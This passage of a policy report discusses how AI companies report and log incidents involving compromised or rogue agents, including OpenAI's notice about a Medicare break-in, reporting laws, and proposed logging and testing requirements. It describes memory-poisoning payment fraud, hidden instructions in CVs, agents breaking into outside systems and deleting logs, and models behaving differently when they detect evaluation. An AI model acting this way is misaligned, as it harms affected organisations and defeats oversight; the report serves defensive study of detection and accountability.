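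Kwon accepted that Services Australia might never have discovered the break-in without OpenAI's email. Many customers with a hijacked agent might also never discover it on their own, because their logs would show only valid credentials and permitted tools.

### Notices to more than 100 organisations

By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. That figure doesn't show how many suffered a break-in like the one at Services Australia. OpenAI described the Hugging Face attack as the most severe case it had found. The company said it was reviewing cases in order of their effect on outsiders and also examining milder abuse, such as spam-like posts, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*.

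Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now notifies an affected organisation even before it fully understands an incident. He said that an alarm now goes off if a model in training uses the internet in an unintended way, and that this let OpenAI warn the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by searching old records, so even a notice sent immediately on discovery would have come almost eight weeks late.

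Anthropic had a longer delay of this kind with the fourth incident it disclosed, in which a model broke into an outside machine in January 2026. ITPro reports that Anthropic identified the transcripts only in August, while preparing material for METR, and then notified those affected.

All these notices concern the laboratories' own agents, so they don't show how often or how quickly either company tells customers that an attacker has taken over an agent.

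### What to put in a notice

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) proposes 17 elements to report when someone attacks an agent, covering the agent's history, its capabilities and any other agents it worked with. Two of the paper's authors compiled the list with input from 23 experts in universities and industry.

The report should follow the agent's trajectory up to the harmful state and include as much as possible of the context (all the text available to the model at each step). It should also give the version number of the agent's memory, or a full copy if the agent could write to it, and the provenance of any outside data. The proposal separates the autonomy the design allowed from what the agent actually did without a person's involvement.

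The purchasing case shows who could supply each of these.

| Element | In the purchasing case | What the model provider may have | What the deployer may have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | The assistant saves note 88, then pays the invoice | The calls the model proposed | The calls the harness sent, and their results |
| Context | The email, the note, the invoice and the employee's request | All the text sent to the model | The same, if the harness saved it |
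| Memory | Note 88 as it was on 15 September | The note's text, once the harness loaded it | The stored note, perhaps without its earlier versions |
| Data provenance | The email that led to the note | Both texts, but perhaps no link between them | The original email, and a link if the harness recorded one |
| Autonomy | The employee approved the payment without seeing the account number | Usually nothing | The approval settings and the approval record |

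Neither the provider nor the deployer could complete the report alone, and the provider can't fill in any of its part if it kept no records. If the provider had to complete every element before warning the deployer, it would never send the warning. The full list therefore works better as a plan for their joint investigation.

Pustozerova and colleagues also distinguish what a company should log from what it should disclose, and leave the second question open. Their list includes authentication tokens, but logs and notices should give only a token's record number. They warn that an attacker might cause an incident to get confidential material into the resulting report. They based the list on expert judgement and did not test it on a real investigation.

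A first notice can be much shorter. The provider in the purchasing case might write:

> On 15 September 2026 at 10:13 UTC, our model proposed a payment of £1,840 for invoice 2207 to account 4471, in response to a request made with your API key ending 7Q2F. The account number was in a saved note. We have seen the same number in emails to other customers, sent in the names of different suppliers. We suspect fraud but have not confirmed it, and we cannot tell whether the payment went through. We recommend that you call the supplier on a number you already had, contact your bank, and copy the note before you delete it. We will write again by 18 September.

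The deployer can search for the invoice or the account number without knowing anything about the provider's systems. The notice separates what the provider knows from what it suspects. Since a fraudster could send a similar message, the notice contains no link or request for a password, and the deployer should confirm the notice through a contact it already has.

### Who must report, and when

Four laws could require someone to report an AI incident. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, including some used in hiring or medicine. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers personal data. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most powerful models.

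| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Would a customer's hijacked agent qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | A national market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | Only if the system is high-risk and the harm is on the list |
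| GDPR | A security breach destroys, alters or exposes personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours for the organisation responsible for the data | The data protection authority, and the people affected if their risk is high | Yes, if it involved personal data |
| California SB 53 | Death or injury from tampering with a model's weights or loss of control of a model, catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in an emergency | Almost never |
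| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same events as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Almost never |

Pustozerova and colleagues point out that under Article 73, a compromise must be reported only if it causes harm, so an attacker could control an agent for months without anyone having to report it. They add that Article 73 has applied since August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

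The purchasing company's fraudulent payment would probably trigger none of the four. If the supplier were a sole trader, though, the account number could count as personal data and the GDPR might apply. The sales agent that emailed a customer list to an outsider is a clearer case, because the list would contain people's names and addresses.

The GDPR is also the only one of the four that requires a supplier to warn its customer. A company that handles personal data for another company must tell that company about a breach without undue delay. Agent vendors often handle data this way, but the duty starts only when the vendor becomes aware of a breach, and a vendor that sees only model traffic may be unsure whether one occurred. The other three rules require reports to governments, which may not pass them on to the deployer.

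The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, also gives the largest model developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report several kinds of serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that neither category clearly fits an incident in which OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki with messages to one another.

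### OpenAI's reporting framework

After the wiki incident, OpenAI told ITPro that the AI community "does not yet have a clear standard for reporting misalignment". It promised a framework, and on 16 September 2026 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six reports. None of the reports covered the Medicare break-in, although OpenAI had emailed Services Australia about it six days earlier.

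Any OpenAI employee can now flag a case, and senior safety staff decide whether to investigate and publish it. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. More complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify someone outside the company, have no fixed deadline, even though these are the cases in which an outsider is most likely to need a prompt warning.

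The Australian government was confused about whether the six- and 12-day targets covered the Medicare case. On 18 September, a minister's aide who had read about the targets in the news asked Services Australia. The agency's security chief replied that he would seek OpenAI's agreement that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent.

The framework covers public reports about a model's behaviour. An agent following a planted instruction might fit OpenAI's broad definition of misalignment, but an attacker using a stolen token without going through the model would not. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI calls the framework a first step towards an industry standard and says it is working on ways to report safety and security incidents to the US government.

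### What Australia plans to require

OpenAI told the Australian government voluntarily, as no rule required it to. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged this in parliament and said they would welcome a duty to report.

On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the Medicare break-in. One was to consider mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government published the recommendations but not the review's findings. A duty to report misaligned behaviour would cover the break-in even though nobody was hurt. The government has yet to decide how long the deadlines would be or write the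 definitions that would determine whether the duty covers a customer's hijacked agent.

The Australian parliamentary inquiry's final report makes 46 recommendations, none of which is law yet. They include clear reporting deadlines for developers of the most advanced models. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) says the committee also wants to stop regulators from using certain information in mandatory reports to impose penalties, though regulators could still penalise a company based on their own investigation.

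### How early and how often

Kwon concluded from the Medicare case that "it is better to inform even with partial information". The recipient can often act before anyone knows all the facts, by revoking a token, stopping a payment or taking a website offline, and can also save evidence that would otherwise expire. A customer that relied on OpenAI's 30-day compliance logs would have had no June logs left when a notice arrived in September.

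Delay also leaves other people exposed. OpenAI knew for 30 days about a flaw in a government server that any attacker could have used. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that the time between detecting a flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. A month is too long even if the true figure is several days.

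Most alerts are false, so if a vendor sent a notice for every one, recipients would soon stop reading them. Some notices would also do harm, for instance by leading a company to withhold payment from an honest supplier that really had changed banks.

Services Australia already had more incidents than it could handle on time. Its privacy incidents rose from 3,646 in 2020–21 to 11,413 in 2024–25, according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*. Auditors found that between July 2019 and June 2025 it processed only 27% of confirmed data breaches within the required time. These were privacy cases, not reports of software flaws, but they suggest that an agency might struggle to keep up with a stream of vague warnings about agents.

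Most of these objections apply more to public announcements and general alarms than to a private notice about a specific event. A vendor can warn one customer about one payment while it is still unsure, and correct the warning later with little harm. Publishing the Medicare flaw before the portal went offline would have shown other attackers where to look. For minor activity such as spam, a weekly summary would usually be soon enough.

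Companies may still withhold a notice if it would expose them to penalties or reveal trade secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues point to European aviation, where the law requires safety incidents to be reported but also protects the people who report them and requires identifying details to be removed. A similar arrangement for agents would give a vendor less reason to delay a notice until its lawyers were certain.

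## How transparency requirements could be set

A company can report a compromised agent only if it discovers the compromise, which may require records that nobody kept. Lawmakers could therefore set rules for record-keeping as well as reporting. The EU has already passed such rules for some AI systems, but they do not apply yet.

### The EU's logging duties

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Most of these systems were due to comply by August 2026, but the EU postponed the rule in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to the products covered by Annex I.

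Annex III includes hiring, credit scoring, education and decisions about public benefits. Annex I covers AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. An agent's classification therefore depends on what people use it for, not on which tools it has. An agent that screens job applications is normally high-risk even if it can only produce a score, while the purchasing assistant is not, even though it can send money to a thief. A vendor can still argue that a system with a listed use is not high-risk because it does only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, unless the system profiles people.

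The Act requires the logs to help identify situations in which the system may become a risk or change substantially, support the monitoring that its maker must do after release, and support monitoring of its operation (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 12 Record-Keeping*). But *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to log. Article 12 lists particular entries only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces.

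If a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV, a log that records only the applicant's number, the time and the score would show that the agent approved the applicant, but not that the CV contained an instruction. A regulator could argue that this log fails the first purpose, and the vendor could reply that the Act does not require it to keep the text of every document. Until a standard or a court settles the point, two vendors could keep very different logs and both claim to comply.

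Under Article 19 of the EU AI Act, the provider must keep the logs for at least six months. The provider is the company that puts the AI system on the market or into service under its own name, which is usually the agent vendor, not the company that runs the underlying model. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance notes, gives the same minimum for deployers under Article 26(6). A business that builds its own hiring agent can be both provider and deployer. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial law already requires.

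Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. If a vendor hosts the hiring agent, the vendor has to keep the logs, and if an employer runs it on its own servers, the employer does. This limit avoids demanding records from a company that never had them. It also lets a vendor reduce its duty by designing the product so that the logs stay with the customer, and the customer may not realise that it now has to keep them.

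Keeping logs for six months would have been enough in the purchasing case, where five weeks passed between the false note and the supplier's question, but some incidents take longer to discover. In August 2026, Anthropic identified a break-in that one of its models had carried out in January. If the machine's owner had deleted its logs after six months, the records of the break-in would already have been gone.

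These provisions cover creating and keeping records, while a separate duty requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems. A company could still meet the six-month minimum with a log that an intruder could easily rewrite.

### What governments advise

Government guidance is more specific than the Act, but it is voluntary. On 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), recommends that developers and vendors build in logging by default, with a unified audit log of exchanges between agents and a readable record of tool calls and their results. It also recommends that vendors and operators log which tools an agent uses, what information it retrieves, and any changes to its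 identity and privileges.

The last item would cover silently inserted memories, which defeated Leong's detector, but only if companies count text the harness adds on its own as "retrieved". The agencies also recommend monitoring prompts, memory, decisions and internal reasoning, but a deployer that rents a model may not receive its full reasoning.

In a hypothetical scenario in the guidance, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. To prevent this, the agencies recommend keeping agents in environments where they cannot write to logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs before it is carried out.

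The agencies acknowledge that agents produce large, repetitive logs that are hard to extract useful information from. They advise companies to store logs efficiently, but they don't set a retention period or list the fields a log entry should contain. They also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which arguably excludes paying invoices.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published further advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* that formal guidance will eventually replace this advice. Turner explains in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the centre wants organisations to be able to analyse an agent's transcripts and traces, together with access, proxy and network logs, both in near real time and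 afterwards. It also wants them to make the logs immutable where possible.

The centre also encourages organisations to make it easy for outsiders to trace an agent's activity to its operator. For example, an agent could use network addresses that anyone can look up, or include identifying information in its messages. For several days, OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the explanation for the July break-in, and such labels might have helped them connect the parts sooner. But agents that get out by an unapproved route may not carry the labels.

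None of this advice includes a way to check that a company has followed it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) reports the same worry from three workshops that NIST held in 2025 for about 200 outside experts and officials from more than ten federal agencies. One participant asked, "How do we trust internal compliance monitoring when there are many compliance failures?" Another pointed out that companies have no incentive to build monitoring features unless customers will pay for them. Participants also said that logging across distributed systems is difficult.

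Rao and colleagues catalogue problems and do not recommend particular logs. They also do not report how many participants held each view, so the catalogue is better evidence of which difficulties exist than of how common they are.

In a report on agents that accompanies the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out ten principles, including traceable identity, auditability and human oversight. They divide responsibility among developers, deployers, cloud companies and open-source projects, because no single party can make an agent secure. They think that many recent AI incidents were preventable with existing methods, and that companies need stronger incentives to use them. A law that gave all four groups the same general duty would provide a weak incentive, since each could leave the work to the others.

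### Identifiers, monitoring and activity logs

In 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed three measures that would give more specific tasks to the company running an agent and to the services it uses.

The company would attach an identifier to some of the agent's outputs, such as a header on each request to the accounting service. The identifier could name one particular agent or show only that some agent was involved. It could also point to an "agent card", a file with information such as the agent's permissions, tools and past incidents, and the companies responsible for it. If a regulator received reports of fraudulent payments, it could use the identifier to find the company that runs the agent and ask that company to investigate or shut the agent down.

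The company and the outside services would also monitor activity as it happens. They can do this without storing anything, so it is possible even for customers with zero data retention. It works best for clear rules, such as a limit on payments. It would not help in the purchasing case, where the evidence is two ordinary sessions two weeks apart.

Finally, the company and the service would both keep activity logs, with more detail for riskier agents. The company's log can show how a tool affected the agent's behaviour, and the service's log can show what the agent did to the service.

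Chan and colleagues worry that governments or companies could abuse such records. If agents do much of a person's work, information about the agents is nearly the same as information about the person, and it may be easier to collect because everything passes through one company. They suggest limiting both how many records an outsider can get and how detailed they are. For example, a regulator might receive only monthly totals of payments and alerts, and would have to give a compelling reason to see the record of task 5081.

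Removing names from records would only partly protect users' privacy. Rao and colleagues cite a warning in later work by Chan and others that timestamps and details of an agent's activities could help an outsider identify its user.

The proposal is harder to carry out when people run their own agents. Chan and colleagues consider asking cloud companies to require their largest customers to prove that they monitor their agents, or having outside services refuse agents without identifiers. Both options would concentrate power. A few cloud companies dominate the market, so monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. If banks and shops accepted only agents from certified companies, people would have to use those companies even if the companies' logging was invasive.

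To reduce these risks, Chan and colleagues suggest starting with voluntary standards and requiring identifiers only for high-risk tools. Independent bodies could issue the identifiers, perhaps on the model of Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites free security certificates. Courts could also consider compliance when deciding who is liable for harm, so that nobody would have to shut out agents without identifiers. Chan and colleagues present these measures as options that need more study, not as rules to adopt immediately.

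An identifier, such as a separate credential for each agent, would help most after someone has noticed a fraud. It wouldn't reveal that someone had misled the agent.

### Four possible requirements

Lawmakers, or large customers negotiating a contract, could require vendors to describe what they can see, log certain events, let customers export the logs, or submit to tests. The table compares these requirements.

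| Requirement | Who has the duty | Proof of compliance | Main cost | How a company could comply only on paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement of what a vendor can and cannot see | Every model provider and agent vendor, for each product | A customer or auditor compares the statement with real records | Staff time, and an update whenever the product changes | Vague wording, such as "we may monitor activity" |
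| Minimum set of logged events | The agent vendor builds the logging, and whoever runs the harness keeps the log | An investigator traces a sample action back to its source | Protecting sensitive data | Entries with tool names but no arguments or sources |
| Customer's right to export logs | Whichever vendor stores them | The customer creates a known event and finds it in the export | Building the export, and securing another copy | Incomplete files, high fees, or deletion before the customer can ask |
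| Independent tests with a simulated compromise | Vendors that offer detection, and vendors that host whole agents | The tester's results, including false alarms | Testers' time and realistic test accounts | Detectors tuned to the test |

### Stating what a vendor can see

Customers currently have to assemble this information from many pages of documentation, some of which may be out of date. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 agents based on public information and correspondence with developers, found that most developers share little about safety and evaluations. That subject is broader than logging, but the finding suggests that voluntary disclosure will be patchy.

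A useful statement could be short. The model provider behind the purchasing assistant might write:

> We receive the requests your software sends to our model and keep them for 30 days. If you have zero data retention, we check each request as it arrives and then delete it, except where our terms allow us to keep it. We do not run your tools, so we cannot confirm that a proposed payment took place. We can read a stored note only when your software includes it in a request, and even then we may be unable to tell that it came from memory. We cannot detect the use of a stolen token at another company's service.

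A customer who read this would know that it had to keep its own log of the assistant's memory and that it should not wait for the provider to report a stolen accounting token.

A general statement can still mislead individual customers, because coverage depends on their settings. For instance, Anthropic's central record includes a developer's Claude Code sessions only under some sign-in methods. A page in each customer's account would be better if it listed what the vendor was currently recording for that customer and kept a history of changes. The page would show if an administrator turned the recording off or moved to a feature that zero data retention doesn't cover.

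Customers need to know which kinds of events a vendor records, but not the exact limits that trigger an alert, so vendors can keep those limits private. Vendors may still object that a public statement would help attackers avoid detection. For example, an attacker who learned that a vendor doesn't record sessions started with an API key might look for such a key. But vendors already publish many of these gaps in their documentation, and an attacker can open an account to find others. If a vendor is about to fix a serious gap, it could tell affected customers first and update the public statement after the fix.

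The statement is the easiest of the four requirements to meet, but by itself it produces no new evidence, because a vendor could comply by truthfully stating that it records almost nothing.

### Requiring a minimum set of events

A minimum standard would remove that option for agents that can do serious harm. For the purchasing assistant, the standard would have to cover everything in the sample record of payment 9313, along with memory writes and permission changes. It should also cover changes to logging, since an intruder may turn logging off first.

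Agent vendors are best placed to build this logging because they supply the harness. The company that runs the harness would have to keep the records, which means the vendor for a hosted agent and the deployer for a self-hosted one. A model provider that only receives requests would have to log only those requests and the model's responses. A company that publishes an open-weight model and receives no data would have no logging duty for other people's agents.

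A vendor could easily satisfy a list of required event types on paper by logging only "memory retrieved" and "payment made", as in Leong's tool-name data, or by using references that nobody outside the company can look up, as in Yun and colleagues' test cases.

Regulators could instead require companies to be able to trace an agent's actions to the user's request, the memories and the documents in the model's input. An inspector would choose a few past actions at random and ask the company to trace each one. If the company could not trace payment 9313 to note 88, and note 88 to the email, it would fail, however many events it had logged.

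A log complete enough to pass inspection would contain secrets and personal data. Keyed hashes and separately encrypted contents would reduce the harm from a leak and let inspectors check most of the links without reading any messages. The company could also require a second person's approval before staff open a message. But someone who stole both the log and the keys could still read everything.

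Employees may object too. A law that required companies to log prompts and file contents would rule out the compromise that Elastic's engineers accepted. The law could limit the harm to employees by letting companies open the contents only when investigating an incident, and by barring them from using the records to assess staff. The second rule would be hard to enforce, because managers can't forget what they have read in a log.

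### Letting customers export their logs

A right to export logs would help customers whose vendors already keep useful records. They could compare the vendor's log with the accounting service's, keep evidence past the vendor's deletion date, and notice when entries stop arriving, as one of OpenAI's customers did.

The right would have to cover retention as well as access. Otherwise, a vendor could let customers export every log but delete the logs after a day. The law could set a minimum retention period, or require the vendor to send entries to the customer continuously. Continuous export suits large companies with their own security teams. A small business might never set it up, so the vendor should also keep a copy for a short time.

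A requirement that model providers return prompts and responses would most help customers that build agents on a provider's API, because Anthropic's Compliance API doesn't return theirs. But many of these customers' prompts and responses already pass through their own harness, where they could log them, probably at lower cost than getting them from the provider. The provider's copy would still be useful for checking the customer's log, because an intruder who tampers with that log can't change the provider's copy.

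If an agent vendor uses one API key for many businesses, the model provider can't safely export the records to any one of them. The agent vendor would have to separate each business's records and pass them on. A law that entitled every end customer to get records from the model provider would, in this case, require the provider to do something it couldn't do.

Exports create another target for attackers. Someone who steals an administrator's password could export months of emails in one file. Vendors could require a second administrator's approval for large exports, notify the customer whenever one starts, and log each one. Cloudflare's intruder needed only minutes, so a notice that arrives the next day would be too late.

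### Testing with a harmless compromise

The first three requirements show whether evidence exists. To find out whether anyone notices a compromise, someone has to stage one.

In the purchasing case, an independent tester could open an ordinary customer account, invent a supplier, and email the assistant a change of bank details. Two weeks later, the tester would have the assistant pay a £1 invoice into an account the tester owns. The tester would record whether anyone raised an alert, how long it took, and whether the exported logs led from the payment back to the email. Other tests could use a copied token from another computer, or a web page with a hidden instruction. Some tests should involve an agent that makes a mistake with no attacker involved, to check that the vendor doesn't report every error as an attack.

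A handful of tests is too few to show that a detector is reliable. If a detector catches a proportion d of attacks and the tests are independent, its chance of catching n in a row is dⁿ. A detector that catches 80% of attacks would therefore catch ten out of ten about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). To show with 95% confidence that a detector catches at least 90% of attacks, the tester needs 29 successes in 29 tests, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05.

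The tester also has to measure false alarms, or a vendor could pass by flagging everything. By the same reasoning, showing that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 ordinary sessions without an alarm. Those sessions could come from real work that the deployer has already checked, which would take much less work than inventing them.

These figures are minimums, because tests are rarely independent. Twenty-nine emails with the same wording but different account numbers are closer to one test than to 29. Testers would have to vary the attack, the timing and the names of the tools. An unfamiliar tool name was enough to defeat Leong's classifier, so a vendor could do very well on a fixed test but badly in practice.

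A vendor might also recognise the test accounts and watch them more closely. Testers could reduce this risk by using accounts that real customers lend them, with safeguards for the customers' data. The AI may recognise a test even if the vendor doesn't. Rao and colleagues cite evidence that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use. A reviewing model that examined sessions more carefully during tests would score too high.

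Nobody has published results from a scheme like this for customers' agents. The nearest precedent is METR and Redwood's examination of OpenAI's internal monitoring. It suggests that outsiders can find faults a company has missed, but it covered OpenAI's own agents and had the company's cooperation.

Tests also carry risks. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Testers should use only accounts and services whose owners have agreed to the test, limit payments, and be able to stop the agent immediately.

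Failing a model provider for missing a stolen accounting token would be unfair, since the provider has no record of the token's use. One solution is to test each vendor only on what it claims to detect in its public statement, but a vendor could then avoid all tests by claiming nothing. Regulators could require vendors that host whole agents to take a basic set of tests regardless of what they claim, and leave the rest to customers, who may prefer a vendor that makes claims and passes the tests.

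An ordinary audit costs less, but an auditor can confirm that a company has a logging policy without finding out whether a poisoned memory would appear in the log. A law that requires audits, such as Illinois' SB 315, can improve agent logs only to the extent that the audits must cover them.

### Matching the duty to an agent's permissions

Applying all four requirements to every agent would be wasteful. An assistant that summarises meeting notes doesn't need the same records as one that pays suppliers. The EU's high-risk list separates systems by use, which makes sense for harms such as unfair hiring. For a compromised agent, what an attacker could do with its tools matters more. The table shows one way to divide agents on that basis, with illustrative periods.

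| What the agent can do | Example | What to log | How long to keep it | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read chosen files, with no way to contact outsiders | Summarises meeting notes | Tool names, times and memory writes | 30 days, on the user's own system | None |
| Change internal records that staff can restore | Updates customer details | Full tool calls, and memories with their sources | Six months | The deployer plants its own test each quarter |
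| Pay, send material outside or change access | Pays suppliers | The same, with approvals and a tamper-evident log | One year | An independent tester plants attacks each year |

For the first group, logs that omit message contents and are deleted after a month would reveal little about the user and contain few secrets. Companies that give agents access to money, external email or administrator accounts would face the highest costs. They could reduce these by removing permissions an agent doesn't need, which would also limit what an attacker could do.

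Small businesses would mostly rely on their vendors, so the law could require vendors to turn on the right level of logging by default. A volunteer who publishes a free agent can't keep logs for thousands of strangers and shouldn't receive them, but could reasonably provide a local log and explain where the software stores it. Elastic's short script for Cursor suggests that a simple version wouldn't take much work, although a tamper-evident log that records the source of every memory would take much more. A business that used the free agent to pay invoices would have to add tamper evidence and memory sources itself.

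Longer retention for the third group makes a leak more harmful, so only a few people should have access to the retained data. The company could delete message contents after six months and keep hashes, tool calls and payment references for the rest of the year. An investigator in month eight could then find every payment to account 4471 but might no longer be able to read the email that started the fraud.

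A company may also put an agent in the wrong group. An agent classed as read-only can still send data out if it can open web addresses, because it can put the data in the address. Permissions also grow over time. When a company gives its note-taking assistant access to payments, the assistant keeps the memories it saved under the lighter rules. Those memories may include a false account number with no record of its source. The company would have to check or clear them before the assistant made its first payment.
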